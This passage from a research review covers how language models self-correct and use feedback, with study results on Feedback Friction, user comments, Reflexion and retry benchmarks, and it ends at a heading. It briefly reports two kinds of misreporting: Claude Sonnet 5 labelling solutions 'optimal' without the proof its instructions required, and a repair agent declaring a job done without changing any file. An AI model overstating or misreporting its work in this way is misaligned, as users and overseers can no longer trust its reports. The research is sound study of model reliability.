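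In another test, models saw only half of the items. They fixed the problems they could see but made little progress on the others. Law was a partial exception to the poor results for self-refinement: Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, did slightly better than ordinary ones. They already do some checking while producing the first answer, which may leave less for a separate review to find. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. In Lee and colleagues' example, it mostly uses later turns to confirm that the existing answer is consistent, not to try a different approach. The models in RefineBench date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates themselves are out of date. Stav and colleagues' results with Gemini 3 Pro suggest that revision can still help newer models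 when the answer is easy to check.

### Finding the first mistake

An early mistake can be hard to spot because every later step may follow correctly from it. If a solution treats "every other day" as "every day", the arithmetic can still be correct, and the first visible sign of the mistake may be an absurd total at the end. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a checker working forwards often identifies the step where the problem becomes visible as its source. Their method checks whether the earlier steps support each step and whether that step supports the next one. It then compares possible sources of the error. It located first mistakes better than the existing methods they tested.

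*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in students' work even when given a reference solution. A wrong guess about the location can also make a model less likely to correct its answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its wrong maths answers unaided, but only 15.5% when the prompt included its own guess about where the error was. Claude 3 Haiku showed a similar drop. DeepSeek's model improved, but it had made only 30 errors, too few to show much.

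Models may also be worse at correcting errors in their own replies than in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake are common in the training data for reasoning models but almost absent from the data usually used to train other models.

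This effect probably explains only a small part of Self-Refine's difficulties, since Self-Refine already moves the draft into a new prompt before asking for criticism. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Changing how a model writes its solution can make errors easier to locate. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models produce one complete reasoning step at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, the software deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what remained. With numbered steps, the remaining text was free of errors in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary reasoning. The researchers located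 the errors using the combined judgement of three other models. Continuing from error-free text was two to four times as likely to produce a correct answer.

In that experiment, the models were told, from an answer key, which solutions were wrong. When they had to judge this themselves, they made 10.9% of their right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of their wrong ones. Revision did the most harm when a model called its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, and when it still found fault with its answer after the last permitted revision. Samanta and colleagues therefore made the system return to the original answer in both situations. With this rule, revision raised accuracy overall, and the method beat Self-Refine on seven of the eight models tested. The rule discards doubtful revisions but doesn't make the models better at recognising a correct answer.

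## Feedback from someone who knows the answer: how much models use

RefineBench gave models a list of the requirements they had missed. A hint on a maths problem is harder to use. A critic who knows the answer explains the mistake without revealing the answer, so the model still has to solve the problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of feedback in *Feedback Friction* and found that models improved a great deal but left much of the help unused.

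### The Feedback Friction experiment

The experiment pairs a solver with a critic. When the solver gets a question wrong, the critic sees the correct answer, a worked solution if the dataset has one, and all the solver's attempts so far, then writes feedback. The solver gets the question again, along with its earlier answers and the feedback on each. This continues until the solver answers correctly or has had ten rounds. The solver never revisits a question it got right, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next.

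The critic is instructed not to reveal the answer. As a safeguard, software searches the feedback for the correct answer and replaces it with the word "masked". For trivia questions, it hides every accepted form of the answer. For ordinary multiplication, it also hides the partial products, because the solver could simply add them to get the answer.

Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. At the lowest level, the solver is told only that its answer was wrong. At the middle level, the solver writes its own feedback but can see the correct answer, unlike in Self-Refine. At the highest level, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the feedback from the same information.

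The nine tasks were two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), two of multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. The solvers, all from late 2024 or early 2025, were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. To save money, the researchers compared the three levels only on the Llama models.

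### Gains and shortfalls

More informative feedback produced higher scores, as expected from the theoretical ranking of feedback types. With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which is 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher than with right-or-wrong feedback. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gain is eight problems, from 14 solved to 22.

The solvers usually improved quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. Even the best ended 15 to 25 points below Jiang and colleagues' target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

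Each GPQA question has four options, and the solver can see which ones it has already tried. A solver that never repeated an option would get every question right by its fourth attempt, even without understanding the feedback. Yet after ten rounds of right-or-wrong feedback, Maverick had solved only about 86%. Jiang and colleagues found that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options.

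The worst results came from multiplication in an altered base. The solver had to read ordinary-looking numbers as base 16, where 7 × 5 is written 23, meaning two sixteens and three. The masking was lighter and hid only the final addition, but no solver got above 20%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback on this task was poor and say they lowered the target to allow for it, but the solvers still missed the lower target. This doesn't show that the solvers ignored the feedback, because they may have lacked the skill to follow a procedure in an unfamiliar number system.

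### How far to trust the target

The target is the accuracy an ideal model would reach if it used all the feedback. The paper gives no formula for it. Jiang and colleagues instead refer readers to their analysis of persistent errors, which suggests the following calculation:

target = final accuracy + (share of problems still unsolved × share of those failures due to "feedback resistance")

If 10% of problems remain unsolved and resistance explains 65% of them, the target is 96.5%.

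OpenAI's o4-mini classified the failures using the full records of problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed 63% to 72% of the failures on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver didn't incorporate it. On GPQA and AIME the figure was 86% to 100%. Most of the other failures involved faulty feedback, even though the critic had the correct answer. Faulty feedback accounted for 25% to 31% of all failures on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA.

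Two people checked samples of these labels and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. The breadth of the label is a bigger problem, because "resistance" includes both a solver that ignores a good hint and one that tries to follow it but gets the algebra wrong. The target therefore assumes that accurate feedback makes every problem solvable. That is a strong assumption for competition problems, so the target is best read as an upper limit on what better use of the feedback could achieve. Some of the percentages may also rest on very few cases. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on GPQA, the split of 85.7% to 14.3% matches seven failures divided six to one.

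### Attempts to stop repeated answers

Jiang and colleagues tried to stop the repetition by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They started at zero and added 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied but were rarely right, and scores barely changed.

They then had the solver write 25 answers in each round, discarded any it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This helped on all four tasks, but scores still fell short of the target. Elimination could explain much of the gain, so the improvement isn't good evidence that the solvers understood the feedback better. GPQA questions have only four options, so one can stay unsolved for ten rounds only if, in most of those rounds, none of the solver's 25 samples contains a readable answer it hasn't already tried.

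### Possible causes

The solvers gave no sign of disagreeing with the feedback. When asked, they responded more than 95% of the time that they understood it, and about as often that they would update their view.

In one example, the question was how likely a random point in a rectangle is to be closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed the region around the centre was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The critic explained that the boundaries are generally slanted lines. Scout agreed, restated the explanation correctly and answered 1/4 again. The correct answer is 1/2, because each slanted line cuts one quarter of the rectangle in half.

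Several explanations for the models' resistance to feedback failed. On PopQA, a topic's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, didn't predict how much feedback helped. Longer calculations didn't make Scout more resistant either, as it improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The failures also weren't limited to a fixed set of impossible questions. At least one of the three Llama models failed on each of 29 GPQA questions, but all three failed on only two of them.

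Confidence is a more promising explanation, although Jiang and colleagues at first ruled it out. The probability a model gave to the words of its first answer was a poor guide to how much it would improve. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues report that a different measure, semantic entropy, does predict resistance. They sampled 50 answers to the same question, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated

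*H* = −sum of *p* × log *p* over all the groups

where *p* is the probability of each group. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is zero. Two equally likely answers give 0.69. When *H* was close to zero, feedback fixed almost none of the errors, but at high values it fixed 40% to 80%. The researchers took these samples with the feedback already in the context, however. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer after reading a correction is already resisting it, so the measure partly describes the problem it is meant to explain.

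Another possible cause is that seeing a wrong answer in the context makes a model more likely to copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies this in small models acting as agents. It defines the "corrective gain" from a failure as

*G* = log *P*(failed action | context before the attempt) − log *P*(failed action | same context plus the attempt and its result)

If a model had a 20% chance of choosing an action before it failed and a 30% chance afterwards, *G* is negative, and the record of the failure made a repeat more likely. The message that the action failed lowers the probability, while the presence of its exact words raises it. Verma's small coding model, which tended to reproduce the program it had just seen fail, fits this account. Jiang and colleagues' solvers also saw all their earlier wrong answers, but the experiment didn't measure whether copying caused the repetition.

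### Leaving the answer visible

An older experiment came closer to separating the information a model receives from the information it uses. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After each mistake, the model received the correct answer and wrote several kinds of reflection. Software removed the answer from the reflections, and the model tried the question again.

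GPT-4 got 78.6% right at first. Its score rose to 82.7% when it was told only that it had been wrong, 87.6% with an explanation of the error and 92.5% with a worked solution. When the researchers left the answers in the reflections, it reached 97.1%, with 29 of its original 214 mistakes still uncorrected.

Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, improved only from 29.7% to 49.5% with the answers left in its reflections, so about 72% of its mistakes remained. The model wrote these reflections itself and may sometimes have failed to state the answer clearly. Even so, the result shows that a weak model can fail to use much of the feedback it gets. Both models are now obsolete, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

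### Corrections from users

Users also have information that a model lacks, although their comments are often short and vague. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected real conversations in which a user had criticised a reply. They kept only comments that would improve the answer for anyone, which excluded matters of taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A model then revised each reply once with the comment and once without it.

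The comments helped both models tested. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 26% to 53%. Each model got one revision with or without the comment, so a second try can't explain the difference.

These figures depend on another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged whether each revision had dealt with the comment. On the real conversations, it agreed poorly with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

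A second test gives firmer evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in good answers and write comments in the style of a hurried user. In one example, the model removed a condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The judge agreed well with people on these cases (kappa 0.81). The table shows how often each model repaired the error. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

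| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even when the comment gave the fix, Qwen3-8B failed to apply it almost 20% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash failed less than 5% of the time.

The study also found that common evaluation methods can hide the benefit. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which of two revisions was better overall, it often chose the one written without the user's comment. For planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only with the comment, the judge chose the repaired answer just 54.6% of the time. Revisions made without comments tended to improve style more than content, and the judge seems to have favored the better style. It was also less reliable on errors that a model of similar ability couldn't find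 unaided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this explains why earlier work, which relied on such comparisons, found user feedback unhelpful.

### Large gains and incomplete use

Feedback can help a model a great deal even when the model doesn't make full use of it. The gain is the improvement over what the model would have done without the feedback, and the shortfall is how far the result falls below what the feedback made possible. The table puts both on one scale by showing how much of the distance from a starting score to a perfect score the feedback covered. The starting score is Maverick's score after ten rounds of right-or-wrong feedback and, for the other models, the score after a revision without any comment.

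| Test | Without detailed feedback | With it | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick, AIME | 46.7% | 73.3% | 50% |
| Maverick, GPQA | 85.9% | 96.5% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real comments | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, real comments | 26% | 53% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 62% |

Qwen3-8B gained more points than Gemini 3 Flash from real comments because it had more to fix, but it closed a smaller share of the gap. Part of the remaining gap is due to the feedback itself, since some real comments contain too little detail to identify a fix. Failure to use feedback is clearest on the planted errors when the comment supplied the fix, because the remaining failures there are mostly failures to use what the comment contained.

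### Tests on newer models

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS models, each as both student and teacher. In the main experiment, the teacher didn't see the correct answer, but the student got feedback only when it was wrong. The table shows the average gain over the first answer, in percentage points, after up to ten attempts.

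| Task | No feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Trying again without feedback produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher. The last column slightly overstates the benefit of feedback, because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results. In the first column, students could still see their earlier attempts, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves, so it doesn't quite measure plain retrying.

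Results varied much more with the student than with the teacher. Solving a problem on the first attempt and using feedback were also different abilities. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. Giving the teacher the answer or a full solution helped only for some tasks and models, so the teacher's lack of information was not always the main obstacle.

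In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested stronger models with a teacher that knew the answer. The teacher gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models several rounds of hints on hard maths, programming and puzzles. GPT-5 generally gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but every model left many problems unsolved. The teacher gave away the solution in only about 0.3% of cases.

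Klissarov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on conversations with a teacher, rewarding the student if it eventually reached the right answer. This changes the weights, but it shows that using feedback is partly a separate skill. For a small Gemma 3 model, ordinary training on single answers raised first-attempt scores just as much, but only the training with a teacher made the advantage grow with each round of hints. Training on maths conversations also helped with programming. Models without this training tended to repeat their first answers, much as Jiang and colleagues' solvers had.

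## Reflexion: written lessons from failed attempts, compared with plain retrying

A model often repeats its old answers when they are in its context. Reflexion, the 2023 system by Shinn and colleagues, usually removes the old attempt from the context and keeps only a short lesson from it. Testing whether the lesson helps requires comparing the next attempt with a retry made without the lesson, and later experiments have made this comparison much more carefully than the original ones did.

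### How the system works

Reflexion has three parts. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, and may be a model, a set of tests or a simple rule. The reflection writer is a language model that reads the failed attempt and writes what went wrong and what to do next time. If *m*ₜ is the memory before attempt *t*, then

attempt *a*ₜ = Actor(task, *m*ₜ)

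score *r*ₜ = Evaluator(*a*ₜ)

reflection *s*ₜ = Writer(*a*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = the most recent reflections in *m*ₜ + *s*ₜ

The memory starts empty. It holds up to three reflections for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming, because the models of the time had short context windows. The loop ends when an attempt passes the evaluator's check or the limit on attempts is reached. In the programming version, the actor's input also includes its last program and the test results.

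### One household task, two attempts

ALFWorld is a set of household tasks simulated in text. The agent types commands such as "open drawer 6", and the simulator replies with what the agent can see. In an example from the 2023 paper, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

On its first attempt, the agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug but didn't notice the lamp. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, but wrote that it had found one and tried twice to switch it on. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed.

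In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, picked up the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

The diagnosis in this reflection was wrong. The order didn't matter, since the agent took the mug first on the successful attempt too. The reflection helped by recording the lamp's location, which the agent had observed on its first attempt and would otherwise have had to find again. A reflection can therefore carry outside information to the next attempt even when its explanation of the failure is wrong.

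### The 2023 results

The evaluators in Shinn and colleagues' experiments used very different information about the right answer. The table shows that information and the main result for each evaluator.

| Task | How the evaluator judged an attempt | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | The simulator signalled success; a rule stopped attempts that looped or passed 30 actions | About 22 points lower, with retries | 130 tasks solved (97%) |
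| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with search | Exact match with the reference answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python functions, GPT-4 | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80%, one program each | 91% |
| MBPP, Python functions, GPT-4 | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80%, one program each | 77% |

The ALFWorld comparison was reasonable because the agent without reflections could also retry after each failure. That agent stopped improving after six or seven rounds, while Reflexion kept solving new tasks across 12 rounds.

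HotPotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Between attempts, the software compared the agent's answer with the correct one and reported whether they matched. This feedback identified which questions to try again, as in the answer-key experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised, but didn't reveal the correct answer.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the written lesson added anything to the raw record of the last attempt. They gave the model the relevant Wikipedia passages, so it only had to reason about them. Including the model's previous attempt raised accuracy, and adding a written reflection raised it by another 8 percentage points.

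The best-known figure, from HumanEval, compares several attempts with one. A smaller experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems came closer to isolating the effect of reflection. GPT-4 solved 60% on its first try and still 60% when it could revise using its own tests but wrote no reflections. With both tests and reflections it solved 68%, a difference of four problems. Reflections without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the model couldn't tell when its program was already right and kept editing it.

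Poor tests also explain the loss on MBPP. Reflexion stopped as soon as a program passed the model's own tests, but 16.3% of the programs that passed on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that meets a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the success rate wasn't rising and the reflections weren't useful. They suggested that the task needed more varied exploration than Reflexion could produce. StarChat-beta, a weak model, also gained nothing from Reflexion on HumanEval, scoring 26% with and without it.

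### VRL-Bench: six attempts, with the first one shared

VRL-Bench, a September 2026 test by Bai and colleagues, compares Reflexion with plain retrying, giving both the same first attempt and six attempts in total. It tests three inexpensive recent models on 100 shopping requests in WebShop and 640 cases in MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks such as filling in a form. The agent retries the same request in WebShop, but each MiniWoB attempt is a new example of the same kind of task, so a lesson has to be slightly more general.

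The table shows the share of cases solved within six attempts. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Environment and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
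| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to +12) |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to +4) |

Reflexion beat plain retrying in four settings and lost in two, but only the 16-point gain is clearly distinguishable from zero. Both losses were with GLM-4.7-FlashX and could be due to chance. The results suggest that the value of reflection depends on the model, but they don't establish that reflecting made any model worse. Bai and colleagues also adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, two methods designed for long-running memories. Each beat plain retrying in some settings and lost in others.

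The largest gain was on WebShop, where the original system had failed, so newer models may write more useful reflections about shopping. Reflexion also used more tokens, with GPT-5.4 nano averaging 78,506 per request compared with 21,703 for plain retry. VRL-Bench gives both methods the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, so its results don't show how many requests plain retry would have solved with 3.6 times as many tokens.

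### Showing the reflections only some of the time

Bai and colleagues then returned to ALFWorld and HotPotQA with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model wrote a reflection after each failure as usual, but the software randomly withheld the stored reflections from later attempts, at rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. Two comparison conditions always or never showed the reflections. The table gives the total percentage of tasks solved after each attempt in these two conditions. HotPotQA allowed five attempts.

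| Task and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, always shown | 56.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| ALFWorld, never shown | 56.7 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| HotPotQA, always shown | 36 | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 | – |
| HotPotQA, never shown | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 | – |

On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections was almost 9 points ahead of plain retrying after three attempts, but it solved no more tasks in the next three. Plain retrying solved another ten tasks in those attempts, which cut the final gap to 1.5 points. The gap in the 2023 paper was 22 points, although the model and the number of attempts were different.

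Withholding the reflections a quarter of the time gave the best final score on ALFWorld, 81.3%, but the worst on HotPotQA, 45%. The differences in final scores could all be due to chance. There was stronger evidence of a difference in average success over the six attempts on ALFWorld, which was 7.1 points higher with 25% withholding than with plain retrying (interval 0.9 to 13.3).

Schedules with similar totals also solved partly different tasks. The shared first attempt failed on 58 ALFWorld tasks. Always showing reflections solved 15 of these that plain retry missed, and plain retry solved 13 that the reflections missed. The best single schedule solved 33 of the 58, while the five schedules together solved 49. Five runs of the same schedule would also solve more tasks together than any one run, so part of this variety is luck. The 13 tasks do show that an agent that fails with its reflections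 may still be able to solve the task without them.

### A conflict over HotPotQA

The two papers report different results for plain retrying on HotPotQA. Shinn and colleagues reported that their agents without reflections never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt, even though they chose their words partly at random. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, plain retrying solved 14 of the 64 failed questions and raised the score from 36% to 50%.

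It is surprising that retries recovered none of the failed questions. In the 2023 experiments, the search agent with GPT-4 failed 61 questions on its first attempt. If each retry had even a 5% chance of success, one round of retries would fail on all 61 only about 4% of the time. The two studies used different models and agent software, which may explain the conflict, but neither team tested this.

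The conflict matters because the original HotPotQA gain looks large only if plain retrying doesn't help. If retrying recovers as many questions as it did in 2026, much or all of a 12-point improvement could come from having more attempts. Exact-match grading adds to the problem because it marks a correct answer wrong when its wording differs from the reference answer. A new attempt can therefore "recover" a question just by matching that wording.

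### Equal budgets and weaker models

A fairer comparison might give each method the same amount of money. Potamitis and Arora (2025) did this in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B on HotPotQA, HumanEval and the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Every method could retry the problems it had failed until its budget ran out. Step-by-step reasoning with plain retrying gave more correct answers for the money than any other method tested, and it solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

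The ranking depends on the budget. On HumanEval, the simpler methods levelled off early, and Potamitis and Arora expected Reflexion to overtake them with a larger budget. Software can check a Game of 24 answer with arithmetic alone, but on HotPotQA the experimenters again had to use the reference answers.

Weaker models seem to benefit most from starting over instead of repairing a failed program. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared five independent programs with up to five rounds of repair that used the error messages. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of four models, solved 79.9% of problems with independent attempts and 76.8% with repair. For the three stronger models, repair did at least as well. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, perhaps partly because it could stop at the first success.

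Verma's experiment on small coding models helps explain the pattern. When a retry prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of the new programs were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% for plain retry. Adding the test output to a bare notice of failure made no measurable difference. Asking for a written reflection reduced the copying, but reflection did worse than plain retry in the model with 1.5 billion weights and about the same in the one with 7 billion.

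Seeing the failed program hurt models most when their first attempts were worst. A model that solved 20.1% of tasks on its first try scored 13.8 points lower than with plain retrying when it was shown its failed program and told the program was wrong. For a model that solved 70.9%, the loss was 1.9 points. A strong model's failed program may need only a small correction, so staying close to it does less harm. Verma also added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt, and this didn't hurt, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the harm.

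### Real Python bugs

Short functions and puzzles leave little to record in a lesson. An agent fixing a bug in a real project has to find the relevant file, understand the surrounding code and interpret the tests, so a record of its last attempt could save a lot of work. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 75 bugs from open-source Python projects.

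GPT-5.4 mini attempted each bug six times and failed 181 times in total. The researchers then retried every failure under five conditions, always starting from the original code. The table shows how often the retry passed the tests for that bug, and how often it did so without failing any other project test that the official fix passes.

| What the retry received | Passed the bug's tests | Also failed no other tests |
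|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| A shortened transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| A lesson the model wrote from that transcript | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| An automatic summary of the failing tests | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| The lesson and the automatic summary | 39.8% | 30.9% |

Every kind of record scored higher than plain retry, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study had too few bugs to settle the question. Ye and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take about two to six times as many.

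Writing a lesson didn't help more than passing on the transcript. On the bug's own tests, retries with a lesson scored 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 8.7 points lower to 4.9 higher, and writing the lesson required an extra call to the model. The lesson did slightly better when other tests counted too. Retries that included the old test output more often produced a fix that failed other tests, possibly because the model aimed its fix at the tests it could see.

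The retries differed mainly in whether the agent made a serious attempt. With no record of the failure, 31% of retries ended without changing any source file, and in some of these the agent just declared the job done. This fell to 18% with a lesson and 14% with the transcript. Among retries that edited a file the official fix changes, success rates were similar, at 44% for plain retry and 47% with a lesson. The agent had only eight responses per attempt, and a higher limit might have reduced the benefit of having a record of the failure.

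A follow-up with 156 of the failures tested whether the agent only needed to know that it had failed. Plain retrying fixed 28% of them, a bare notice of failure 31%, a lesson 37% and the transcript 43%. The transcript's 12-point advantage over the notice was significant, which suggests that the details were useful. With the larger GPT-5.4, the lesson did about as well as plain retrying (47% and 48%), while the transcript reached 58%, but that test had only 85 failures and none of the differences was significant.

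Whether a retry succeeded depended far more on the bug than on the kind of record. In the main experiment, all five retries failed for 63 of the 181 failures, and all five succeeded for 17. Finding the right file was rarely the main difficulty. In 93% of cases, the lessons named a file that the official fix changes, yet retries succeeded only slightly more often when the first file listed was correct (38%) than when it wasn't (35%).

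### When the feedback names the defect

*DecompGym*, the October 2026 test of algorithm design, shows the clearest recent gains from reflection. Twelve models each attempted 81 problems, and 119 of the 972 first attempts failed. One retry with a reflection fixed 94 of these failures, while one fresh attempt fixed 67.

In the reflective condition, the same model read the failed program, its output and the checker's explanation, then wrote advice for the next attempt. Reflective retries succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the checker had rejected the method and explained why, compared with 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the result wasn't close enough to the best possible one.

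Much of the difference came from Claude Sonnet 5 breaking one rule. The instructions told the models not to label a solution "optimal" unless their program had proved that no better one existed. Sonnet 5 often used the label without such a proof, and on one problem it did so in all ten fresh attempts. A reflection based on the checker's explanation usually fixed the mistake. If the checker had ignored this kind of mistake, reflection's lead after one retry would have been 8 failures instead of 27.

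This is still a benefit of feedback. Although the rule was in the instructions from the start, fresh attempts after a rejection passed the method check much less often than reflective ones. But the result is little evidence that reflection helps a model invent a better algorithm. The reflective retries also had the previous program to work from, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the program from the effect of the advice.

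Reflection's lead shrank with more attempts. After ten attempts, reflection had solved 117 of the 119 failed problems, and fresh attempts had solved 110. On these problems, reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed, which makes it worthwhile when each attempt is slow or expensive.

### How a wrong diagnosis narrows later attempts

A plain retry may take a different approach by chance. A reflection makes some approaches more likely and others less, which helps if the diagnosis is right and hurts if it isn't. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models this mathematically for step-by-step reasoning. In that model, a reflection helps by identifying the earliest wrong step. If it identifies a later step instead, the next attempt can keep the earlier error and fail again.

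In a WebShop example from Bai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano bought a kosher sea salt that only partly matched the customer's request. With Reflexion, it bought the same salt on all five remaining attempts, although a different salt would have met the request.

Reflexion doesn't usually cause such literal repetition. On ALFWorld, later attempts exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions about 11% of the time when the agent saw its reflections and 38% when it didn't. No exact repeat succeeded. But an agent can change its actions while still acting on the same mistaken idea, and attempts with changed actions also failed 80% of the time on ALFWorld and 94% on HotPotQA.

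*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found a similar pattern on an open-ended task. Reflection raised pass rates, but about 85% of the reflective attempts repeated the kind of mistake the model had made before. Just asking the model to retry worked about as well as some of the prompts that guided its reflection.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for repetitive reflections in the published logs of Reflexion on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that had required at least one reflection, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to find. In the most extreme case, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

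This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper lists the mug task as solved after those 14 reflections, which is hard to explain if the agent had been pursuing a tomato all along. Dixit and colleagues took each target object from the name of the task's folder, so a mismatch between the folders and the logs could produce the same result. They also reran the 16 tasks, clearing the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory took one each without it, which fits the idea that the reflections were hindering the agent. The other 14 still failed after ten attempts, even though the original logs list them as eventually solved.

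To fix this, they gave the reflection writer facts from the log instead of asking it to work out the failure itself. A simple program picked out commands that had no effect and commands that the agent kept repeating. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time without this help but solved only two.

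The model that explains a failure is usually the one that failed, and Shen, Shen and Yao (2026) argue in *CoMem* that its reflections tend to restate one explanation. They train a separate model to predict several ways an attempt might go wrong, based on successes and failures from other tasks, and show the agent a different set of predictions on each attempt. The agent's weights stay fixed.

### VEX²: dividing the remaining attempts

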